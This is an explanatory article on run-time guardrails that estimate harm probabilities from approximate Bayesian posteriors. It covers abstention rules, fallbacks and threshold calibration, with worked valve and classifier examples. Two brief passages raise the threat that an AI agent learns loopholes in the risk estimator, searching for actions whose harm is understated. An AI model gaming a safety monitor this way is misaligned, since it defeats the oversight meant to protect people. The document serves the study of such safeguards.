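# Abstention and safe fallback when posterior inference is unreliable

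## What does it mean to abstain because a posterior looks unreliable?

Abstention, in statistics and machine learning, is the choice to give no answer or take no action when an answer would be too risky. A program that reads medical scans abstains when it passes a doubtful scan to a radiologist without labeling it. Usually it does so because its probabilities don't favor one diagnosis strongly enough, such as 55% for one and 45% for another. It may also abstain because the probabilities come from a long calculation that may have gone wrong. In that case, even a low estimate of risk is not reassuring, because the estimate itself may be wrong.

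In some AI safety proposals, a system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm before taking it, and proceeds only if that probability is low. The estimate comes from Bayesian inference, which is approximate in any realistic setting, and the size of the error is usually unknown. The system therefore needs a way to detect a bad estimate at run time and something safe to do when it detects one.

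### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis after taking the data into account. To compute it, we multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

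Suppose an AI system is about to open a valve in a chemical plant to full pressure. The valve is either intact or worn, and maintenance records suggest that one valve in ten is worn. A sensor has just shown a brief dip in pressure. Such dips occur in 20% of tests on intact valves and 80% of tests on worn ones.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the dip | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Chance of a burst at full pressure |
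|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| Worn | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each by 0.26 gives the posterior. The harm probability of opening the valve is the chance of a burst under each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior and summed: 0.69 × 0.0001 + 0.31 × 0.05, or about 0.0155. Nearly all of that comes from the less likely hypothesis. This is typical of safety questions, so an error in a low-probability part of the posterior can make the harm estimate badly wrong.

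With two hypotheses, the sum is quick to compute. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, test a run-time check on a toy problem with ten yes-or-no unknowns, which make 1,024 hypotheses, few enough to list in full. Three hundred yes-or-no unknowns make about 2 × 10^90 hypotheses, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the division step needs the total over all of them. Continuous unknowns turn the sum into an integral that rarely has a formula. Sometimes a model's structure makes the sum manageable, but this is unlikely for a model of the world at large. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accept that exact Bayesian induction over world models is typically intractable and look to approximations.

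### Four ways to approximate

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through the space of hypotheses one step at a time. In its simplest form, each step proposes a move and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of prior times likelihood at the two points, so the hard-to-compute normalizing total cancels. Over a long enough run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) calls MCMC the gold standard but adds that its guarantees typically hold only as running time grows without limit. A chain that starts among the intact-valve hypotheses may not reach the worn-valve ones before the deadline.

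Importance sampling draws hypotheses from a convenient distribution and weights them to correct for its mismatch with the posterior. The weight of each draw is its prior times its likelihood, divided by its probability under the convenient distribution. This works well when that distribution resembles the posterior. Otherwise, a few draws may have nearly all the weight, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on them.

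Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *AIDE* (2017) points out that, unlike with sampling, some error remains even with infinite computation, because the family generally does not contain the posterior. The user also cannot calculate the size of this error directly, because the divergence depends on the same total that made exact inference impossible.

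Amortised inference does most of its computation in advance. One simulates many pairs of hidden parameters and resulting data, then trains a neural network to produce a posterior from the data. After that, getting a posterior for a new observation only requires running the network. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the name refers to spreading the training computation over all later uses. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025), the network converges on the true posterior when the number of simulated pairs grows without limit, the network is flexible enough, and only the true distribution can optimise the training score. Amortised inference suits systems that have to decide quickly, and Bengio and colleagues name it as a plausible route to a practical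 guardrail. But it gives weak assurance about any single case. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, point out that the network has no known error bounds for data outside the range of its simulations.

All four are forms of approximate inference, and they usually don't provide a measure of their own error. There are partial exceptions, such as the computable error bounds for variational approximations that *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* derives under some conditions on the tails of the distributions. Still, in a survey about the field's open problems, members of the computation section of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis repeatedly asked for better tools for judging whether an approximation is fit for use, and *Grand Challenges in Bayesian Computation* (2024) includes this problem in its list of challenges.

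In the valve example, suppose the approximation puts the probability of wear at 0.01, while the exact posterior puts it at 0.31. The harm estimate then falls from 0.0155 to 0.0006, and no one could detect the error from that value alone.

### The verifier and its threshold

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" to mean designs with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier takes both and produces a quantitative assurance that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification. Formally, the specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The world model may be a single model or a distribution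 over many, in which case a posterior is the natural choice.

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues is a simple verifier that calculates a harm probability for each proposed action and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold C. In the valve example, with C set at 0.001, the guardrail rejects the action when it uses the exact posterior but allows it when it uses the faulty approximation. A more cautious version replaces the average with the highest harm probability among all hypotheses that are still plausible, which is 0.05 for the valve. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, that maximum is at least as high as the true risk. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set with high probability.

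However, the proofs concern the exact posterior. The paper lists as open problems how to estimate it efficiently and how to correct for the errors of a learned estimator. It also lists a worse problem, that the agent proposing the actions may have learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

The guaranteed-safe framework has a related gap. Its definition accepts an estimated bound on harm that becomes correct as computation grows. But on its 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, probabilistic inference with only that assurance is at level 6, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, where one knows how much a finite run has left uncovered. A system doing approximate inference against a deadline is at level 6, and run-time abstention is an attempt to cope with this weaker assurance.

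### Refusing because of the answer, refusing because of the calculation

A trustworthy posterior can be a good reason to refuse. The harm probability may be above C, as with the valve, or the plausible hypotheses may disagree so widely that the cautious estimate is above C even though the average is not. In either case the inference has worked correctly, and the remedy, if there is one, is to gather more evidence, for example by inspecting the valve.

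The refusals discussed here occur instead because the calculation behind the estimate is too unreliable to support a decision. Inspecting the valve does little to fix a Markov chain that has got stuck, but more computation or a different algorithm might help.

Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, show the distinction in a setting where the mathematics is fully explicit. A Gaussian process is a probabilistic model of an unknown function, and its posterior has an exact formula that becomes too expensive on large data sets. Practitioners therefore use cheaper approximations and treat the output as if it were the exact posterior. Wenger and colleagues split the variance in two:

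combined uncertainty = mathematical uncertainty + computational uncertainty

Mathematical uncertainty comes from limited data and would remain even with an infinitely fast computer. Computational uncertainty comes from stopping the calculation early and shrinks to zero as the calculation finishes. Where there are no data, mathematical uncertainty can be large, but computational uncertainty is small because the prior is already close to the posterior. Computational uncertainty is large where data exist but the algorithm has not yet processed them. A standard approximation that ignores it can understate the uncertainty in these regions, even though they look well covered by evidence.

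That clean split depends on the linear algebra of Gaussian processes. A posterior over whole theories of the world lacks that structure, so nobody can calculate its computational uncertainty directly. The width of the approximate posterior is no substitute. *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference* (2025) separates precision from accuracy, because repeated estimates may cluster tightly around a distribution far from the true posterior. A rule that abstains only when the posterior is wide will miss this case.

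A posterior can also be unreliable because the model is wrong. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) distinguishes two ways a neural posterior can fail. The model may misdescribe reality, or the network may train badly on an adequate model. It adds that reducing one problem can often worsen the other, because more accurate simulators run more slowly and so supply fewer training examples. If valves can also fail by corrosion and no hypothesis includes corrosion, even a perfect calculation gives the wrong harm probability, and checking only the calculation won't reveal the error.

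### Checks, a rejection rule and a fallback

The mechanism has three parts. Diagnostics are quantities that the system computes from an inference run as evidence of whether the run can be trusted. A rejection rule lets the action go ahead only if the diagnostics pass and the estimated harm probability is at most the threshold C. The fallback is whatever takes over after a rejection.

The workflow of Li and colleagues has all three parts, in a setting with no physical risk. They analyse thousands of data sets with one amortised network. A first check measures how far each data set lies from the training simulations and rejects it if it falls outside the range that covers 95% of them. Rejected data sets go to importance sampling, which has its own diagnostic, and those that fail it go to MCMC.

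Both kinds of mistake are possible. On one benchmark, the first check rejected 481 of 10,000 test data sets drawn from the same source as the training simulations. The network's answers on those 481 appeared to be good, so these were false rejections. A test that cuts off the outermost 5% will produce about that many by design. The opposite mistake, a silent failure, is an unsound posterior that passes every check. The first check cannot rule out silent failures because, as Li and colleagues warn, a data set close to the training simulations does not necessarily get a better posterior.

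Their fallback is a slower and better calculation, which suits a statistician who has time to run it. A machine in motion needs an action, and switching off may not be a safe one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use. They ask for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the whole system to a safe state, as in the Simplex architecture from control engineering, where a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one. The backup itself needs checking before anyone relies on it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) includes the feasibility of the backup among its run-time checks, along with the freshness of the observations, the applicability of the world model and the support for its risk bounds. Its safety filter may also modify an action, which gives the system an option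 between proceeding as planned and abstaining.

### Adding up the harm

To assess how safe the whole arrangement is, let p be the probability that a proposed action causes harm, given everything on record at the time of the decision, and let q be the system's estimate of p. The rule accepts the action only if q ≤ C. For a tolerated estimation error ε, the posterior is sound for this decision if p ≤ q + ε. An unsound posterior understates the probability of harm by more than ε. Overstating it matters too, but leads to needless rejection.

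Harm can then come about in three ways, and their probabilities add:

P(harm) = P(harm, accept, sound) + P(harm, accept, unsound) + P(harm, reject)

In accepted cases with a sound posterior, p is at most C + ε, so the first term is at most (C + ε) · P(accept and sound), which is no more than (C + ε) · P(accept). With an unsound posterior p could be anything up to 1, so the only safe bound on the second term is the probability of the case arising at all. For the third, let h be the harm rate of the fallback in rejected cases. This gives

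P(harm) ≤ (C + ε) · P(accept) + P(accept and unsound) + h · P(reject)

Suppose C = ε = 0.001, coverage (the share of cases in which the system acts) is 0.95, silent failures occur in 0.0005 of all cases, and h = 0.01. The terms are then 0.0019, 0.0005 and 0.0005, and the bound is 0.0029, nearly three times the designer's stated threshold.

| Setting | (C + ε) · P(accept) | P(accept and unsound) | h · P(reject) | Bound |
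|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0029 |
| C halved, same coverage | 0.0014 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0024 |
| Ten times as many silent failures | 0.0019 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.0074 |
| Fallback ten times as harmful | 0.0019 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0074 |

The threshold is the easiest number to change, but it affects only the first column. No choice of C makes up for poor diagnostics or a poor fallback.

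Rejecting more cases does not always help either. Moving a batch of cases from acceptance to the fallback lowers the bound only if the share of unsound posteriors in the batch exceeds h − (C + ε), which is 0.008 here, or one case in 125. Below that share, the fallback adds more harm to the bound than the extra caution removes. Chow's rule, from pattern recognition, treats this kind of trade-off in general.

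An unsound posterior's errors need not fall at random across actions. An agent that searches many candidate actions for one that passes will tend to find those whose harm the estimate understates, which is the loophole problem again. This is a reason to count every silent failure as a certain harm, even though that may seem too pessimistic. Some errors may fall on harmless actions, and most might if they fell at random.

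The meaning of the bound also depends on what p refers to. If p is the harm probability under the exact posterior, the inequality covers errors of computation, and its left-hand side is a probability within the model. To read the bound as a frequency in the world, one has to count errors of the model as well, either in ε or among the unsound cases. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar device, with the exact posterior as its target. It assumes that the estimate lies within δ of the exact value with probability greater than 1 − β, and includes a margin of δ in each threshold decision. Here δ corresponds to ε, and β limits the share of unsound cases. In the paper's argument, β goes to zero as computation grows. The paper doesn't cover corrections for finite computation, so it gives a designer with a fixed amount of computation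 no value of β to put into the sum.

The last term is the easiest to get wrong. The fallback runs only on cases that the diagnostics rejected, and whatever made inference fail there (a damaged sensor, an unfamiliar road, a plant in a state that nobody simulated) may also impair the fallback. Suppose an engineer instead tests the fallback on ordinary cases, finds harm in one case in a thousand, and enters h = 0.001. The term is then 0.00005, which looks negligible. If the harm rate on the rejected cases is really 0.2, the term is 0.01 and the bound rises to 0.0124, most of it due to the fallback.

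The figures of Li and colleagues hint at the same effect. MCMC succeeded on all 56 data sets that reached it in the benchmark with ordinary data, on 87 of 120 in a benchmark whose test data deliberately came from a wider range than the training data, and on 69 of 98 in a collection of real mouse experiments. This is only a hint, because the benchmarks also differ in how hard the models are, and failing to converge is not the same as doing harm. Still, MCMC, which its users regard as the gold standard, failed on more than a quarter of the cases that reached it in two of the four problems.

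Bengio and colleagues (2026) measure the harm of releasing a prediction relative to the harm of withholding it, and they acknowledge that this assumes withholding is the conservative option. Where abstaining carries its own risk, the threshold needs a separate analysis. That risk is h in the accounting above, and it can be estimated only from rejected cases, which are slow to collect. Supporting h ≤ 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent rejected cases in which the fallback did no harm, or about 6,000 decisions at a rejection rate of 5%.

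## When is refusing to act better than acting on a doubtful estimate?

A threshold on the harm probability, such as the 0.001 used for the valve, needs a justification. The usual one is that refusing is better when acting on a doubtful estimate would lead to a greater loss on average. C. K. Chow first worked out this comparison in 1957, for machines that read characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

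### Chow's rule

Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention d, where d lies between 0 and 1. If the most likely answer has posterior probability m, answering costs 1 − m on average and abstaining costs d. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − m > d, which is the same as

m < 1 − d

Suppose that passing a scan to a radiologist is a fifth as bad as a wrong diagnosis. Then d is 0.2, and the program should answer only if its leading diagnosis has a probability of at least 80%. With only two possible diagnoses, the leading one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the program would never abstain if d were above 0.5.

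If the posterior is exact, no other rule has a lower expected cost, as Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. The reasoning also works for losses that don't just score predictions as right or wrong. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to reject when the prediction's expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting.

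Whether refusing is better depends largely on the penalty for abstaining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests language models on scientific claims. It penalizes wrongly supporting a claim more than wrongly refuting one, and does not penalize abstention. Those penalties alone would favor abstaining on every claim that is not certain, so the paper also needs a requirement on how many claims the system answers.

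*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies Chow's rule to an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and abstaining scores at least 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 10, p has to be at least 91% for the agent to answer.

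### From wrong answers to harmful actions

In a safety decision, the alternative to the proposed action is the fallback. Let g be what the action gains over the fallback, leaving aside any harm from the action, and let L be the loss if the action does cause harm. If the harm probability is p, the expected advantage of acting is g − pL. The system should therefore act only if

pL < g, or equivalently p < g/L

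The threshold C is g/L. If opening the valve now gains 1 unit over waiting for an inspection, and a burst loses 1,000 units, then C is 0.001.

The gain from acting has to include avoiding any risk that the fallback carries. If waiting would cause an equally large loss with probability 0.0004, avoiding that risk is worth 0.4 units, which raises the gain to 1.4 and the cut-off to 0.0014. A dangerous fallback therefore justifies acting at a higher risk, so a cut-off that suits a parked car may be wrong for the same car on a motorway.

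Now suppose the system estimates a harm probability of 0.0005. The expected loss is 0.5 units, which is less than the gain, so the action passes. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the calculation went wrong, and that the true probability is 0.02 if it did. The overall probability of harm is then

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001475

The expected loss is now 1.475 units, so the system should refuse. Most of this loss comes from the second term, which is 0.001 on its own. Even an estimate of zero would have been too high to pass.

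The difficulty is that nobody knows the 5%, since approximate inference usually doesn't measure its own error. The 0.02 is a guess too, and the answer is sensitive to it:

| True harm probability if the calculation failed | Chance of failure at which acting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% |

A designer who assumes that every failed calculation causes harm can therefore tolerate only about one failure in 2,000 accepted cases. Diagnostics help by lowering the share of failed calculations among accepted cases, even if they don't improve the estimate.

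According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the standard way to use Chow's rule is to put estimated posterior probabilities into the formula as if they were exact. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are impossible to know in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) found in experiments that the rule was inappropriate when the probability estimates were unreliable. It also tested an alternative that sets its cut-offs using error rates observed on labelled data.

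*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) partly answers this objection by pointing out that the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls. With d at 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8, so a program answers at a leading probability of either 0.88 or 0.96, and an error of that size doesn't change the decision. This is much less reassuring when the cut-off is a permitted harm probability of 0.001. An error of 0.01 changes few decisions at a cut-off of 0.8, but it is ten times the permitted harm probability.

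### Well-measured and poorly measured risks

Chow's rule uses only the average probability, so it treats a well-measured risk and a poorly measured one alike. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that there are two distinct grounds for abstaining: too little evidence, and strong evidence that rules out every definite answer. To illustrate the second, they imagine 100 people who are identical in every recorded respect, exactly 50 of whom have some attribute. Any single prediction for the group will be wrong about half the time, and collecting data on more people of the same kind won't change that.

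*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a rule that abstains only on the first ground. The rule calculates the expected regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best prediction someone could make if they knew the true probabilities. For the group of 100, the regret is close to zero, so the rule would answer.

Acting whenever the regret is small may suit a program whose user wants the best available guess, but it would make a poor safety rule on its own. If every available action carried a well-established 2% risk of an explosion, the regret would be zero and the system would go ahead. The regret is also calculated from the posterior, so a failed calculation can make it look small. For a single decision about harm, it makes sense to base refusal on the average probability of harm, whether that reflects a known risk or uncertainty about the risk.

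### Coverage and selective risk

Costs can be very hard to state. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of choosing the cost of disengaging an autopilot. Instead of setting a cost, the paper follows El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), who describe an abstaining system by two numbers and let the user decide how to balance them.

Coverage is the probability that the system accepts a case. Selective risk is the average loss among accepted cases. If every error has a loss of 1, it is

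selective risk = P(accepted and wrong) / P(accepted)

Most systems give each case a confidence score and accept the case if its score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both coverage, the share of cases accepted, and risk, the error rate among accepted cases. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Suppose 60% of cases have a 1% chance of error, 20% have a 5% chance and 20% have a 30% chance, and the score ranks them from safest to riskiest. Accepting every case gives an expected error rate of 7.6%. Rejecting the riskiest 20% lowers the rate to 2%, and rejecting the next 20% as well lowers it to 1%.

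| Accepted cases | Coverage | Errors as a share of all cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% group only | 60% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1% and 5% groups | 80% | 1.6% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Chow found that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates alone. As the penalty for abstaining rises, the rule accepts more cases, and each new case adds its own probability of error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) writes the error rate as an integral of the threshold over the rejection probability. The calculation requires no labelled cases, but it depends on an exact posterior. If the posterior understates the risk, the calculated error rate will too, so this method would not reveal the problem.

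A limit on selective risk can accept cases that Chow's rule would reject, because it restricts the average error rate among accepted cases, while Chow's rule judges each case separately. Suppose some cases have a 1% chance of error and others have a 5% chance. If abstaining has a loss of 0.03 and an error has a loss of 1, Chow's rule accepts only the 1% cases. A 3% limit on selective risk also accepts the 5% cases if there are enough 1% cases to bring the average down to 2%. Likewise, a system that performs thousands of trivial actions a day can meet a strict limit on average harm while taking a few actions whose expected harm is far above the cut-off for a single action.

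The curve also depends on how well the score ranks cases. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network. One was the network's highest output value, and the other was how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the first gave an error rate of 10% and the second more than 20%.

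Rabanser shows why recalibration often fails to close such a gap. The usual methods adjust the scores to match observed frequencies but keep the cases in the same order, so thresholds on the new scores can only accept the same sets of cases as before. If a score ranks a failed calculation among the safest cases, a threshold can exclude it only by excluding nearly everything else.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

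*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing the threshold as the central calibration problem. One way to choose it is to count errors on calibration cases, which are labelled cases kept out of training. For a given threshold, let n be the number of accepted calibration cases and k the number of errors among them. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the error rate b at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n cases would be only δ, say 5%. The true error rate exceeds this bound in at most a fraction δ of calibration samples.

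Here the score can be anything, even a number that isn't a probability or that comes from a badly wrong posterior. The count includes every error the labels reveal, whatever its cause. Calibration therefore offers a way around the unknown 5%, because one observes how often the whole system goes wrong.

If many thresholds are tried, one may look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore use a binary search, which takes about 13 steps for 5,000 calibration cases, and divide δ equally among the steps. Their theorem guarantees that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

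They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered every time. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test cases and got 0.9% of those wrong. These test results are more dependable than the bounds in the paper. For this target, the paper gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence, based on about 31 errors in 3,900 accepted cases. The paper's formula actually gives a bound of about 1.3%, even before any correction for trying several thresholds.

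Dong and Shinnou (2026) apply the approach to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They fix K candidate thresholds in advance and calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each at confidence 1 − δ/K. They then choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping its bound within the permitted error rate α. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that α is unattainable. The score in their main experiments is semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question ten times.

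The choice of bound can determine whether any acceptable threshold is found. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/γ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where γ is the permitted chance of failure for one threshold. On trivia questions with a 5% error limit, it yielded no acceptable threshold in any of 100 random splits of the data for six of the seven models. The Clopper–Pearson bound yielded one in every split for four of the seven.

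Two details weaken the guarantee in these experiments. The theorem requires the correction for K thresholds, but Dong and Shinnou leave it out of their experiments. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues after a failure, going through every score in the calibration set and keeping the last threshold that passes.

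The method guarantees only that, with high probability, it will either find a good threshold or find none. When a limit is barely attainable, the few thresholds it does find may therefore be mostly bad. On a test of common-sense questions with a 5% limit, the method found no threshold for the model Vicuna-13B in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, the average error rate among accepted answers was 5.5%.

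### Limiting harm over all cases

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a different kind of guarantee, which applies when tightening the threshold can never increase the loss on any single case. Selective risk does not meet this condition. If a system accepts ten cases and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If a tighter threshold removes five of the correct cases, the risk rises to 20%.

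The condition does hold for the loss that equals 1 when the system accepts a case and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. A tighter threshold can only turn a 1 into a 0. The method then uses the loosest threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n now counts all calibration cases, including rejected ones. The extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the new case. With this threshold, the probability that the system accepts the new case and is wrong is at most α.

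In the sum for total harm, this limits both terms for harm after acceptance together, and nobody has to know which posteriors were sound.

But the guarantee limits the harm rate across all cases, including those where the system abstains, so the rate among cases where it acts can be much higher. If α is 0.0001 and the system acts in only 1% of cases, up to 1% of its actions could cause harm. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and new cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An unlucky calibration set may therefore yield a threshold whose harm rate exceeds the limit for as long as it is in use.

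*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against ranking such guarantees by strength, since they control different quantities.

| Method | Quantity it limits | Sense in which the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate among accepted cases | With probability 1 − δ over calibration sets |
| Dong and Shinnou | Error rate among accepted cases | With probability 1 − δ, the limit holds or the method finds no threshold |
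| *Conformal Risk Control* | Accepted errors as a share of all cases | On average over calibration sets and new cases |

Recent work relaxes the condition on the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition matters because it makes the procedure stable, meaning that leaving out one calibration case does not damage the result. Other stable procedures can also have guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that, with a list of m thresholds, the risk may exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n).

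With 100 thresholds and 10,000 calibration cases, that excess is about 0.02, ignoring constant factors. This is tolerable if the limit is 10% but far too large if the limit is very small. Reducing the excess to 0.0001 would take about 460 million cases.

### When calibration cases stop representing new ones

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The proofs by Geifman and El-Yaniv and by Dong and Shinnou make the stronger assumption that the cases are drawn independently from one fixed source.

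The assumption can fail when the world changes, for instance when a plant installs a new type of valve. It can also fail when an agent learns which proposals pass the threshold and starts to make different ones, which the old calibration cases no longer represent. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses part of this problem by calibrating how an agent chooses its actions, using data from a policy that is already safe.

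*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested certified thresholds for a small language model after changes in the data, using nine altered environments with three training runs in each. At a permitted error rate of 10%, the error rate among accepted cases averaged 7.5% but exceeded the limit in 8 of the 27 tests, even though the calibration data included stand-ins for the changes. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the theory to data that are not exchangeable, but deciding what to do with unfamiliar cases involves more than thresholds.

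Exchangeability also supports a guarantee only on average over the whole mix of cases, so a threshold may meet its limit overall while failing on a rare type of case that accounts for most of the danger. Calibrating on that type alone would help, but there may be only a handful of examples.

### The cost of certifying rare harms

Suppose a system has acted in n calibration cases and caused no harm. If its true harm rate were b, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − b)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

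b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. Dividing it by 0.01 gives the 300 harmless cases for a fallback with h ≤ 0.01. A bound of 0.001 needs about 3,000 cases, and a bound of 0.0001 needs about 30,000.

The approximation is for large n. The exact upper bound is 63% after three clean cases and 3.0% after 100. O'Neill and Costello use nearly the same pair of samples to show that an observed rate of zero can lead to very different estimates of the underlying rate. Their Bayesian estimate, which starts from a uniform prior, is (K + 1)/(N + 2), where K is the number of positive cases among N. It gives 20% for zero in three and about 1% for zero in 100.

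A single failure raises the requirement considerably:

| Failures among accepted cases | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

These figures are for one threshold chosen in advance. If the designer compares 100 thresholds and divides the 5% among them, the designer needs about 76,000 accepted cases, even if none of them was an error.

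A system also has to be much safer than one harm in 10,000 cases to have a good chance of proving that it meets that bound. If its true harm rate is one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without causing harm. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

Conformal risk control needs fewer calibration cases because its risk limit holds only on average over calibration sets. If the calibration set contains no accepted errors, the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so 9,999 cases are enough for α = 0.0001.

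Each case also needs a known outcome. 30,000 labelled cases are easy to obtain for a language model answering trivia questions, but they might take years to collect for an AI system that runs a chemical plant, where each failure would be a real accident unless the tests took place in a simulator. A simulator allows many more tests, but the calibration cases are then exchangeable with new ones only if it reproduces the plant well enough. The guarantee of Dong and Shinnou also requires the model to stay fixed, so cases collected before an update can't be used to certify the updated system.

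The 3/n bound doesn't use any knowledge of how the system works. An engineer may have excellent physical reasons to think a burst is unlikely, and a Bayesian analysis can use them to reach a low harm probability from far fewer cases, which is why a posterior is attractive for safety decisions. But the conclusion then depends on the model and the calculation being right. A designer can check this by counting outcomes in a modest number of cases if the harm probability is around one in ten, but at around one in 10,000 will often have to rely on the posterior with too few outcomes to check it.

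### Training a model to abstain

The methods so far put a threshold on a finished model, but a model can also be trained to abstain. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained a network to learn prediction and rejection together, and reported a consistently better balance of risk and coverage than existing methods.

For language models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues take a different view in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026). They argue that earlier comparisons often confused better abstention with more abstention. For example, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only its most confident 5%, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage (the share of questions answered)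 fixed.

They also distinguish between reducing errors by producing better answers and reducing them by getting better at identifying which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then abstains on 30, of which 24 would have been wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net seven of those 70 answers, nine errors remain and the risk falls to 13%, even though the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

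The study applied this analysis to TruthRL, a training method that gives a reward of 1 for correct answers, −1 for wrong answers and 0 for abstentions. It compared the trained versions of three models with thresholds applied to the original versions, on three sets of factual questions. When TruthRL abstained, the original model's answer would have been wrong 84.3% of the time on average. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on a cruder confidence score based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. TruthRL still had lower risk than the thresholds because its answers were better.

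Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a confidence threshold afterwards. Their strongest version took its confidence score from a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. At matched coverage, its average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat two other abstention training methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points. The lead over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model in the study, and TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

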